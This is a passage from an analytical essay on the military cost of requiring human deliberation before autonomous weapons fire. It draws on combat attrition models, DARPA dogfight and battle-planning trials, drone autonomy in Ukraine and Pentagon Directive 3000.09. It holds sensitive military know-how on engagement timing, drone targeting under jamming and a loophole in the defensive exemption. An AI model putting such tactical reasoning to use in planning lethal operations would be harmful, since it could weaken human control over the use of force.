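*Attrition Modeling in the Presence of Decoys* (Gaver and Jacobs, 1997) models a similar disadvantage. It extends the square law to a peacekeeping force, Blue, which must spend part of its effort examining people it will not shoot because its opponents mix with civilians. In the paper's example, 100 opposing fighters stand among 50 civilians, both sides' weapons are equally good, and the first side to fall to 85% of its strength loses. Even if Blue never mistakes one group for the other, it loses with 120 units and wins with 130. If it recognises only 80% of the fighters it examines, it loses with 130 and wins with 140.

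Their formula puts the break-even points at about 124 and 139. It also implies that Blue would need more units in a fight to the finish, about 141 even with perfect identification. These figures are of the same order as the penalty for going from 20 to 25 seconds per kill. But Blue needs most of the extra units because there are civilians among the targets, which would burden any force that checked its targets before shooting, whether a person or a computer did the checking.

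### More reviewers, same wait

The obvious way to speed up human approval is to employ more people. How much that helps depends on whether a force needs to reduce latency, the time one decision takes, or increase throughput, the number of decisions it completes in a given time.

If ten targets appear at once and each needs five seconds of judgment, one reviewer takes 50 seconds to judge them all. Ten reviewers working in parallel take five seconds, and so would a hundred. Extra reviewers restore throughput, but they don't reduce latency unless they can divide a single decision into parts, for instance with one person checking the target's identity while another checks who is nearby.

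The number of reviewers needed to keep a weapon busy is the length of the pause divided by the time per kill, rounded up. With a five-second pause, a weapon that kills every 20 seconds needs one reviewer, who can study the next target while the weapon engages the current one. A weapon that kills every two seconds needs three reviewers for the same pause and 30 for a one-minute pause.

With enough reviewers, the 12% and 87% penalties disappear, because after the first approval the weapon again destroys a target every *k* seconds. But the delay before the first shot remains, and the state still needs extra units to survive it. Hiring reviewers therefore solves the problem of delay in a long battle but not in an ambush.

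Working ahead like this also requires a supply of visible targets and approvals that stay valid. If a bus pulls up beside an approved target, someone has to look again. Some shooters cannot work ahead because they must finish with one target before starting on the next. Taylor and Neta (2001) derive the rate of destruction for shooters who acquire targets one after another, which depends on the expected time to acquire each target. Review time would lower that rate just as longer acquisition time does.

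### When the first volley settles it

In the duel formula B's chance of a hit is the same in every second, so a short delay always costs less than a long one. Missiles that arrive together do not behave like that. Armstrong (2005), in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, explains that warships have come to rely less on guns and more on guided missiles, such as the Exocets that struck at British ships in the Falklands in 1982. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School therefore replaced Lanchester's continuous stream of shells with separate volleys, or salvos. The basic equation in Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, comes down to this:

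Ships disabled = (accurate missiles fired − missiles stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

Anthony Cowden, a retired US Navy captain, works through an example in *Distributed Maritime Operations* with two fleets of six ships each. Every ship carries eight missiles, can stop six and takes 2.64 hits to disable. If both fleets fire, each launches 48 missiles and stops 36 of the other's, and the 12 that get through are enough to disable 4.55 ships. If one fleet's missiles land before the other has fired, the second fleet has about one and a half ships left, which can launch fewer than 12 missiles. The first fleet can stop 36, so it should suffer no damage.

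Cowden counts the exchange as simultaneous if each fleet fires its missiles before the other's arrive. As long as A's pause for deliberation ends before B's missiles land, A loses the same 4.55 ships as it would have without the pause and does the same damage in return. If the pause lasts longer than the missiles' flight, A's reply achieves nothing.

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover 150 kilometres, so A could pause for a minute and still have ample time to respond, provided it already knows where B is and learns of the launch at once. If A first notices the missiles when they are ten seconds away, a five-second pause uses up half of that time, while the crew also has to defend the ship.

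Extra units help less here than under the square law. Hughes uses the aircraft-carrier battles of 1942, in which each carrier's aircraft could on average disable about one enemy carrier. A force of three carriers facing two loses nothing if it strikes first. If both sides strike together, it destroys both enemy carriers but loses two of its own, whereas under continuous gunfire it would lose about three-quarters of one carrier. If it strikes second, it has one carrier left against two and cannot win. It would need four carriers, twice as many as its opponent, to survive a first strike and still destroy both enemy carriers.

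This is the best mathematical support for the premise that acting first gives a decisive edge. But Hughes attributes that edge mainly to scouting, or finding the enemy first. A minute of deliberation matters when two fleets find each other at nearly the same time, but it is unlikely to change which fires first if one finds the other an hour earlier.

### What a slower side can buy instead of speed

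A state can compensate for its pause without shortening it. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the duel where A pauses for five seconds.

| What A changes | A wins the 2-second duel | A wins the 20-second duel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 39% |
| Its weapon kills twice as fast | 5% | 52% |
| It detects B three seconds earlier | 18% | 45% |
| It can take one hit and fight on | 16% | 68% |
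| Its decoys draw half of B's fire | 19% | 59% |

In the fast duel, a better weapon barely helps A, and every measure that helps A survive the pause helps more. None of these measures is enough on its own, but with the last three combined, A wins 74% of the 2-second duels even with the pause. This is evidence against the claim that a side that waits five seconds in a two-second fight must lose whatever else it does. It doesn't show that A can deliberate safely, because B can take the same measures, and A's advantage would then shrink or vanish.

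Outranging an opponent helps in much the same way as detecting it early. If A's gun outranges B's by a kilometre and B approaches at 20 metres a second, A can fire for 50 seconds before B can fire back. Hughes goes further and calls a ship on the open sea "unassailable" if its missiles outrange the enemy's, it can reliably find and track every approaching enemy, and it can do its job without coming closer. The tracking condition is hard to meet.

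Hardening is especially valuable to a side that expects to fire second. Hughes finds that staying power, the ability to take hits and continue fighting, is the design feature whose value depends least on how a battle unfolds, and that it helps even when tactics are poor. It should therefore also help when the opponent has a head start. He also thinks US warships have too little staying power compared with their striking power.

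Decoys can make a large difference in a missile fight because small changes in the defence have large effects on how many missiles get through. If every ship in Cowden's example could decoy one more missile, each fleet would stop 42 of the 48 instead of 36, and the damage would fall by half.

Dispersal is riskier. Suppose A splits its six ships into two groups and B finds only one. B may waste its whole salvo on those three ships while all six of A's ships fire back, which helps A overall, though the three crews fare badly. This requires the two groups to coordinate. If the three ships B has found fight alone, B sends 48 missiles against defences that can stop 18, and the three ships' own 24 missiles do no damage. If officers must also approve the strike, the time needed to coordinate adds to the time needed to deliberate.

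Hughes considers numbers the most consistently useful advantage. For a fleet to match an opponent with twice as many ships, each of its ships needs twice the striking power, twice the defences and twice the staying power. He finds no reliable ranking among the other attributes, because their value depends on the circumstances of the battle. A state should therefore be wary of any general claim that armour, sensors or decoys will compensate for its deliberation requirement.

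### Models with a decision in them

Most combat models leave out decisions or fold them into a single number for a unit's effectiveness. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) criticizes earlier work in Lanchester's tradition for treating decisions sparsely. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the few models that explicitly include decision speed. Each decision-maker moves at their own speed around a circle that represents Boyd's OODA loop, and tries to stay in step with their own side and ahead of the other.

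A side's lethality then depends on its average lead. If the two sides are level, each fights at half effectiveness. If one side is a quarter of a loop ahead, it fights at full effectiveness and the other cannot hurt it at all. A side's lethality also falls if its own members get out of sync with each other.

In one example two forces of 2,100 have equally good weapons, but Red's decision-makers are better connected and on average about 10% faster than Blue's. Red wins over a wider range of settings than Blue, though Blue also wins in some cases, depending on how far ahead each side tries to stay. In one case neither side holds a lasting lead, and Red wins because of a slight initial advantage. When Ahern and colleagues let casualties weaken a side's ability to keep up with its enemy, one of Blue's victories becomes a defeat, because Red's better-connected network holds together as losses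 mount.

So the faster side does not always win, even in a model built around Boyd's idea. But the model cannot confirm that idea, because Ahern and colleagues assume that being ahead makes a force more lethal. The assumed relationship between delay and lethality matters a great deal. A side that always ran five seconds behind would lose about 5% of its effectiveness if the loop took ten minutes, and all of it if the loop took 20 seconds. The duel formula gives a much smaller loss for a five-second delay in a 20-second fight. Nobody has the combat data to determine which curve is right, and neither model includes a pause that a government has imposed to allow for judgment.

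### What the arithmetic leaves out

Hughes acknowledges that such models can predict little. He describes a test against 14 naval battles of the two world wars, in which simple equations reproduced the main results, but only with inputs observed in the battles themselves, such as who was surprised and how often the guns hit. He argues that without those inputs, no model, however complex, would have done better. He adds that models of ground combat have matched history poorly. *Estimating attrition coefficients for the Lanchester equations from small-unit combat models* (2023) still finds Lanchester's equations valuable for studying new technology, but warns that their inputs are uncertain. The percentages above are best read as comparisons between fast fights and slow ones.

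The duel also has no wrong targets. Every shot is aimed at the enemy, so a pause can only do harm, and the result leaves out the mistaken strikes that deliberation is supposed to prevent.

The formula also leaves out learning. B would soon discover how long A's officers wait and might time its attacks accordingly. A's officers would get quicker with practice, either because they had become better at judging or because they had stopped trying to judge, and the formula would show the same smaller *d* in both cases.

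The calculation also leaves out politics. In peacetime, a finance ministry can decide that human judgment is worth the price of 12% more units. If the government doesn't learn that it needs them until the first week of a war, it cannot buy them in time, and shortening the pause may be the only adjustment left.

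## Which engagements are decided in seconds

A five-second pause is disastrous in a two-second duel but hardly matters in a ten-minute one, so its effect on a whole war depends on how many engagements are that short. Defenders of the deliberation requirement say very few are, and Scharre largely agrees about the present. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that machines control only a "very narrow domain" of war, namely air and missile defence, and that even there forces have not used the automatic modes widely in combat.

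### Sorting engagements by the time available

Speed makes a deliberation requirement hard to meet only when very little time passes between identifying the target and the last useful moment to fire, and nobody could have approved that target earlier. The table covers both conditions, and its times are approximate. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over a ship's horizon, 25 kilometres away, arrives in 83 seconds. A small attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds.

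| Engagement | Time available | Could a person approve the target earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal missile defence (stopping a missile near the end of its flight) | A few seconds to about 80 | Only in general, by switching on an automatic mode |
| Counter-drone fire | Seconds | Only in general, as above |
| Close air combat | Fractions of a second for a shot, a minute or two for a fight | Often, if the pilot identifies the opponent before the fight starts |
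| Electronic warfare and cyber operations | Seconds or less once they begin | Usually in attack, seldom in defence |
| Mobile targets, such as artillery | Minutes | Sometimes, but someone has to check again who is nearby |
| Planned strikes, ground manoeuvre, blockade | Hours to weeks | Yes |

Electronic warfare and cyber operations can be the fastest engagements, but a rule about lethal force affects them least. Switching radio frequencies to escape jamming kills nobody, and neither does most malicious software. Where a cyber attack could kill, for instance by cutting a hospital's power, the attackers can deliberate while they prepare it.

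How long a mobile target stays exposed limits the time for deliberation. Suppose enemy guns stay in the open for ten minutes on average, and a gun still in the open is equally likely to leave in any given second. A one-minute pause then lets about 10% of them escape, and a five-second pause less than 1%. An escaped gun can fire again, perhaps at a city, but the officer who paused is usually still alive and can try again, unlike the loser of a duel.

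Slow operations can also contain fast engagements. A navy may blockade a port for weeks and then have 80 seconds to save a ship, and the blockade may depend on that ship.

### What the air-combat trials tested

An AI program has outfought a human pilot in simulated close air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest between eight companies' AI pilots in simulated F-16s, then put the winner against an experienced Air Force pilot. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat the pilot 5–0. The five fights took ten minutes in all, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

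Heron's program, Falco, had trained on at least four billion examples, and commentators called its aim superhuman. It beat the other programs even though it adjusted its controls only about ten times a second, while many of them seemed to do so about 50 times. Both rates are far beyond a person's. Heron says the slower rate made the aircraft fly more smoothly, which kept the opponent in its sights for longer.

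The contest also favoured the software. Falco received the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which no real sensor would provide. The pilot used a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, and brought habits from training, where safety rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft or taking certain head-on shots. Those habits did not limit Falco, which benefited from the pilot's reluctance.

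A limitation that matters more for a deliberation requirement is that neither side had to decide whether to fire. An aircraft did damage automatically whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. Heron admits that this meant it didn't have to teach Falco when to fire. So the trials compared flying and aiming, both of which a state can leave to software while still requiring human approval to fire.

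How much of a disadvantage human approval would be depends on what the person approves. If a pilot had to approve each burst of gunfire, the chance to fire would pass before they could answer. The pilot could instead identify the other aircraft as an enemy before the fight and approve the whole engagement, leaving the software to choose its shots. The defeated pilot, call sign "Banger", wanted something close to this, and said that against a single adversary they would love an autonomous aircraft to take the head-on shot. Approving the engagement in advance works less well when two aircraft meet unexpectedly or when friendly aircraft are in the same fight.

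DARPA and the Air Force then moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified F-16, which they flew 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it fought an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first test of its kind. An officer said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour in nose-to-nose passes. If that was their closing speed, they were just over one second from collision. Two pilots stayed aboard the X-62A for safety. Officials refused to say who won, but said that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). The public evidence therefore shows that software can fly a real dogfight safely enough to test, but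 not how often it wins.

### Battle plans in under a minute

In 2020 Tim Grayson, then a director at DARPA, called dogfighting a "closed-world problem" that AI could learn well, and said machines were still a long way from managing a battle. In 2025 the US Air Force tested software on part of that job in three experiments called DASH ("Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming"), two in the middle of the year and one in September. It compared plans made with software against plans people made in the traditional way.

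| Experiment | Speed of the software | Speed of the people | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | About seven times as fast as people | Baseline | Similar error rates |
| DASH 2 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Similar accuracy overall, but some of the software's plans were unworkable |
| DASH 3 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% workable from the best tool, 48% from people |

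The Air Force and one of its generals described the second experiment differently. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). One fault was proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Both accounts can be right, because people also make many unworkable plans under pressure. Claude's example still matters for deliberation, because an officer who glances at such a plan for five seconds could easily miss the fault.

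The software won most clearly in the third experiment. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes how teams from six companies and one Air Force unit worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning long-range strikes or moving aircraft to another base. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports how Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, explained the operators' poor performance. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, and the operators, who had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, often forgot details under stress. The makers of the best tool had put all the data into a uniform format beforehand, which nobody is likely to do for a commander in the middle of a battle.

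Planning software still saves enough time that a state should want it, and a deliberation requirement doesn't prevent the state from using it. Suppose a staff takes 19 minutes to make a plan and one minute to judge it. With software that plans in one minute, the staff can issue an order in two minutes instead of 20. An opponent that uses the same software and skips the judgment needs one minute, so the requirement still doubles the time to an order. But if an aircraft then takes 20 minutes to reach its target, the state's total is 22 minutes and the opponent's is 21.

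An officer can have time to review plans even when software generates thousands, because only the one chosen for each problem needs approval. In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for about 20 problems. Spending five seconds on each of 6,000 options would take an officer more than eight hours, but spending one minute on each chosen plan would take about 20 minutes. Somebody still has to narrow down the 300 or so options for each problem, and if the software does it, the officer judges only the plans it selects.

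None of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use, and drafting plans is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, a tool that drafted plans instantly would shorten the process by less than 8%. The Air Force can automate other steps too, so this limit is temporary. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports Ohlund saying that the 2026 DASH experiment no longer aimed just for faster reactions. Operators faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and had to weigh trade-offs. A minute of human thought is most likely to help with problems like these.

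### When jamming cuts the link

Both sides in Ukraine have added autonomy to their drones to cope with jamming, which breaks the radio link between a drone and its operator. Without that link, the operator cannot approve anything. This autonomy therefore doesn't show that war has become too fast for human approval, though people often cite Ukraine as proof of that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications a stronger argument for autonomy than speed. Horowitz told Schneider that constant Russian jamming had led Ukrainian developers to build weapons with "last-mile autonomy". If such a drone loses its link in the last kilometre, it can continue to the target by itself. At 100 kilometres an hour, that kilometre takes 36 seconds, which would give an operator plenty of time to reconsider if the video were still coming through.

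*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to The Decoder's summary, Ukrainian forces often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS attributes the gain to drones no longer needing constant steering or a stable link, an explanation that doesn't depend on a quicker decision to attack.

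Reported hit rates for AI-guided drones deserve some caution. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that hit rates rose from 20% to 80% with a module that costs about $70, but the data were preliminary and came from one brigade. A Ukrainian operator quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) said a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could also reach 80%. If so, much of the gain may come from helping less skilled pilots or from drones surviving the loss of their signal. Another operator told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was still "raw" and coped badly with moving vehicles. According to DW, German media reported in early 2026 that the AI-equipped HX-2 drone had low hit rates, which its maker, Helsing, disputed.

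Whether last-mile autonomy conflicts with a deliberation requirement depends on when the link fails. If the operator has already studied the target, locked the drone onto it and decided to attack, a person has made the judgment that the rule demands, and losing the link only ends the time available to decide. The remaining danger is that the drone will switch to something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

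Better target-recognition software can make early human approval more practical, even though it sounds like a step towards machines choosing targets. CSIS reports that the distance at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. If jamming blocks the operator's link over the last 500 metres, a drone that recognises targets at 300 metres can't lock on until after the operator has lost contact. If it recognises them at one kilometre, the operator can choose and approve the target while the link still works, and the drone can finish the attack alone.

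Requiring human deliberation puts a state at a greater disadvantage when jamming starts before anyone has seen a target. A drone that isn't allowed to choose its own target then has to turn back, crash, or fly to a fixed point someone approved earlier. An opponent whose drones can choose from a library of permitted targets will carry out some strikes that the first state forgoes, and hiring faster approvers won't recover any of them.

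Russia and Ukraine also get around jamming by connecting drones to their operators with thin fibre-optic cables. The Institute for the Study of War found that both countries struggled to apply machine learning to drones at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and mass-produced fibre-optic drones instead. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective. A cable adds weight, can break and limits the drone's range, but it keeps a person in control all the way to the target. It doesn't make that person any faster, so the two armies would have had little reason to buy it in bulk if slow human decisions had been the main problem.

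### When deciding is not the slow step

Critics of machine-speed war argue that decision-making rarely holds an army back outside the few engagements that last seconds. They are responding to claims like one by Alex Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, who wrote in 2025 that AI agents could go from a first strike to a decisive victory before a less advanced enemy understood what was happening. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, calls this kind of thinking "technological mysticism" and replies that judgment, culture and politics also shape wars. That is true, but it doesn't show that speed is unimportant.

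The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes prediction easier, but that a commander also needs good data and the judgment to say which outcomes matter. Data and judgment become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and both are scarce in war because the enemy hides and deceives and one's own side disagrees about its goals. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty and organisational friction more often than rapid robotic victories. On this view, an army that removes the approving officer saves a few seconds but is still short of good data and judgment.

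Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argue that machine learning generalises from past examples, whereas command in war requires people to form the best explanation of a situation that may have no precedent, and that more data or computing power cannot close the gap. The results of DASH 3 count against this argument. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, and the best tool produced workable plans twice as often as the people did. However, the tool had clean data and a clear statement of the commander's intent. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do well in those conditions, so the result counts less against their view.

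In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), the political scientist Stephen Biddle points out that Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv in 2022 but stalled in the south in 2023, with broadly the same technology on the battlefield. He attributes the difference mainly to how deep and well prepared the defences were, and how well each side used cover, dispersal and reserves. Armies take weeks or months to dig such positions and train troops to fight this way, so an extra minute before each shot would change little. However, Biddle wrote before drones were as numerous at the front as they are now, and it is unclear whether the pattern still holds.

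Supply also limits how many strikes a unit can make. A unit that receives 50 attack drones a day and takes a minute to judge each strike spends 50 minutes a day on judgment. Skipping deliberation would save that time, but the unit would still have only 50 drones a day. The Australian Army Research Centre regards the ability to design, build and adapt uncrewed systems quickly as a core determinant of success in battle. A state can update its drones' software every week and still require an operator to deliberate before each attack.

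The argument that a state can hold out while requiring human deliberation is strongest for armies that run short of weapons, targets or information before they run short of time. It is weaker when many targets appear at once, because there may be too few reviewers to keep up even if each decision takes only a few seconds.

### Swarms and shorter exposures

The main counterargument is that more engagements will be decided in seconds. Scharre expects this to happen over several decades, largely because of swarms, which are large numbers of drones that coordinate with one another. Armies have teams, companies and battalions because no commander can direct 10,000 people individually. Scharre argues that software has no such limit, so a swarm could attack from several directions at once and rearrange itself as the enemy reacted. People might then be able to change the swarm's general instructions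 but not intervene in each move.

A swarm sent against one tank formation can comply with an approval rule, since a person can approve the formation before launch. But if each of 1,000 drones finds a separate target on the way, a reviewer who takes five seconds per target needs 83 minutes to approve them all. The rule is difficult to apply mainly when swarms search for scattered targets and reassign them in flight.

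Automation by both sides can shorten engagements even without swarms. When an army cuts its kill chain from 20 minutes to 95 seconds, enemy gunners have a strong reason to fire and leave sooner. If they learn to leave after 97 seconds, the 95-second chain still catches them, but with a five-second pause added, the shell lands on an empty position. Earlier in this competition, when gunners stayed a minute longer, the same pause would have made almost no difference. Mobile targets could therefore move from the minutes group to the seconds group, although the speed of guns and trucks limits how quickly they can leave.

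The trials of 2025 and 2026 moved in that direction, mostly in the steps around the decision to fire. In tests that ended in April 2026, the X-62A intercepted a crewed jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The AI locked onto its targets itself, which people had done in the earlier dogfights. By July an AI was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human on the loop, according to DARPA (2026). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now fly mock dogfights routinely and that combat beyond visual range is next.

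Longer range may give people more time to decide. A missile that averages one kilometre a second takes 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres, so a pilot who deliberates for five seconds can usually still fire before the enemy's missile arrives. Breaking Defense reported that in Swedish trials in 2025, Helsing's software flew a Gripen fighter through several manoeuvres at such ranges and cued the pilot to fire, but left the decision to the pilot.

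The US Air Force has so far kept the same division of labour for its new drone wingmen, which will fly alongside crewed fighters. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force) states that these aircraft will not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator can decide to release one. One of them, the YFQ-42A, fired its first missile in November 2026, after earlier flights to check that it carried out operators' commands precisely (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Air Force could change this policy without inventing much, since software can already fly a fighter and lock onto a target. Jamming may test the policy before speed does, because a drone that needs permission to fire can't do so once it loses its link to the operator.

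The Decoder reports that AI applications in Ukraine handle particular functions, such as reconnaissance, target recognition and navigation, but that none runs the full chain from identifying a target to striking it. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the present stage "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. DroneXL judged in October 2025 that full autonomy was still years away, but that forecast deserves less weight after a year of rapid progress in AI. The volume of planned strikes in the 2026 Iran war suggests that these have sped up too, but reviewing more strikes per day requires more reviewers rather than faster ones.

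Fast engagements have probably increased most for people defending against drones. A crew that could once jam an approaching drone now has to shoot down any that can finish the flight without an operator, and may have 18 seconds to do it. The $70 module lets the attacker's operator approve a target early and the drone continue after contact is lost, which leaves the defender hardly any time to deliberate.

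## Exempting defence while attack waits

A crew with 18 seconds to stop an attack drone loses a lot if deliberation takes five of them. A state could exempt such crews and still require deliberation before attacks. "Defence" here means stopping a weapon that is already on its way, whichever side started the war. An army resisting an invasion is therefore attacking when it shells the invader's guns, and its officers would have to deliberate first.

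### Why a pause costs more in defence

An attacker usually chooses when an engagement starts, so its officers can deliberate beforehand. Defenders learn of the attack when a missile appears, and its speed determines how long they have to respond. Their targets also tend to be easier to identify. An object skimming the sea towards a warship at 300 metres a second is almost certainly a missile with nobody aboard, whereas a truck on a road could be carrying rockets or food.

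Suppose the crew's gun needs six seconds for each attempt to hit the drone and succeeds half the time. In 18 seconds the crew gets three attempts, and the drone gets through one time in eight. After a five-second pause the crew has time for only two attempts, and the drone gets through one time in four. By contrast, if an enemy gun stays in the open for an average of ten minutes, an officer who pauses for five seconds before shelling it loses the target less than 1% of the time.

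Those figures cover only the cost of waiting. To set it against the benefit, let *p* be the chance that the software is right about the target, *x* the extra chance that a real target gets away because of the pause, and *L* the number of people it then kills. Let *c* be the chance that the pause leads someone to catch a mistake, and *H* the number of people a mistaken shot kills. On average, the pause saves lives if:

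(1 − *p*) × *c* × *H* > *p* × *x* × *L*

The table uses invented values for three engagements. All three assume that a target that gets away kills 20 people and that a five-second pause prevents half of all mistakes, which is generous for so short a pause.

| Engagement | Chance the software is right | Extra chance a real target gets away | The pause saves lives if a mistaken shot kills more than |
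|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaching a base | 99% | 12.5% | 495 people |
| Enemy gun near a village | 90% | 0.8% | 3 people |
| Possible missile near an airliner route | 90% | 12.5% | 45 people |

The first two rows support treating defence and attack differently. But in the third, the crew should pause even though it is defending and has very little time, because an airliner can easily carry 150 people. Defence is easy to exempt when the sky contains only missiles and drones, and much harder when it also contains crewed aircraft. In 2003, for example, Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets over Iraq.

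Attackers can't always deliberate beforehand, either, because doing so works best against targets that stay where they are. Tan imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The officer approved a strike on a formation in a particular place, so it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. Under a deliberation requirement, someone would have to look again, and if the enemy had jammed the link, the swarm would have to abandon the attack.

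The exemption also does not cover close air combat, where each pilot attacks and defends at once. But it would free missile defence and counter-drone fire from the deliberation requirement, and these are the lethal engagements where seconds matter most often.

### The exemption in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive already exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. To qualify, a weapon must "intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and protect an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. It may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, and an operator must be able to end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

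A weapon that qualifies skips only that review. It must still allow for human judgment, comply with the law of war, and undergo legal review and testing. The directive never required a pause before attack, so the exemption only spares defensive weapons a bureaucratic step. But anyone drafting a rule that did require deliberation would need similar wording to exempt defence, and the directive shows where such wording is weak.

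One weakness of the condition is the word "materiel", which means military equipment and so would seem to include crewed aircraft and boats. The condition rules out weapons that pick out individual people, but it doesn't ensure that nobody is inside the target.

The exemption has also grown. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited it to weapons defending manned installations and weapons on board the manned platform they were protecting. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network. It also exempts weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, a robot dog, provided it shot at equipment and not personnel.

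The best reason to exempt defence is that people may die if it is slow, but this reason doesn't apply when the thing under attack is a robot. Exempting the defence of robots also blurs the line between defence and attack. A commander could send an uncrewed vehicle up to an enemy position and let it "defend" itself against every weapon it met there.

The directive has two safeguards against such drift. Officials must document that a weapon falls within the exemption, both before development and before fielding. Commanders must not modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption unless they get the senior approval that the exemption waived. Both rules would also be sensible for a deliberation requirement, although they depend on the Pentagon policing itself.

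Crews also have to know that an exemption covers them, or they will wait for permission they don't need. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong.

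Tan thinks the directive most naturally implies that the US does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. But nothing in the text forbids officials from approving one. The rules may also change more often. The 2012 version lasted more than a decade, whereas the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

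### Where the five seconds come from

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress treat attack and defence differently in law. The law would require a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. An operational commander could also waive the minimum when a mission made that necessary, but Congress would have to be notified, much as it already is of covert action and some cyber operations. Anyone who wanted to remove the human decision would then have to justify doing so.

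The group says that people need roughly three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven seconds. It cites a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe and a Dutch study of driving.

The driving study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), concerned people who must suddenly take over from a self-driving car. Thirty-four drivers each watched 24 animated clips, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and said which were going faster or slower than their own. As the clips got longer, the drivers' errors about position stopped shrinking somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, while their errors about speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

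Nobody in the experiment watched for five seconds, so it cannot show that five is enough. It also timed only how long people looked. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer and had nothing to decide, whereas an officer has to look, think and decide within a single time window.

The comparison could also mislead in the other direction, because an officer who has been following a target for minutes already knows most of the scene and can read speeds off a screen instead of estimating them. But the officer may have to work out whether what looks like a rocket launcher really is one, while the drivers already knew that everything on the road was a car.

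Earlier driving research, which Lu and colleagues summarise, gives the five-second figure some support. In one simulator study, few people coped safely with a hazard after two seconds' warning, but people given five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden hazard as reliably as if they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter later put the time that visually distracted drivers need at about seven seconds. Most of these results suggest that drivers need more than five seconds.

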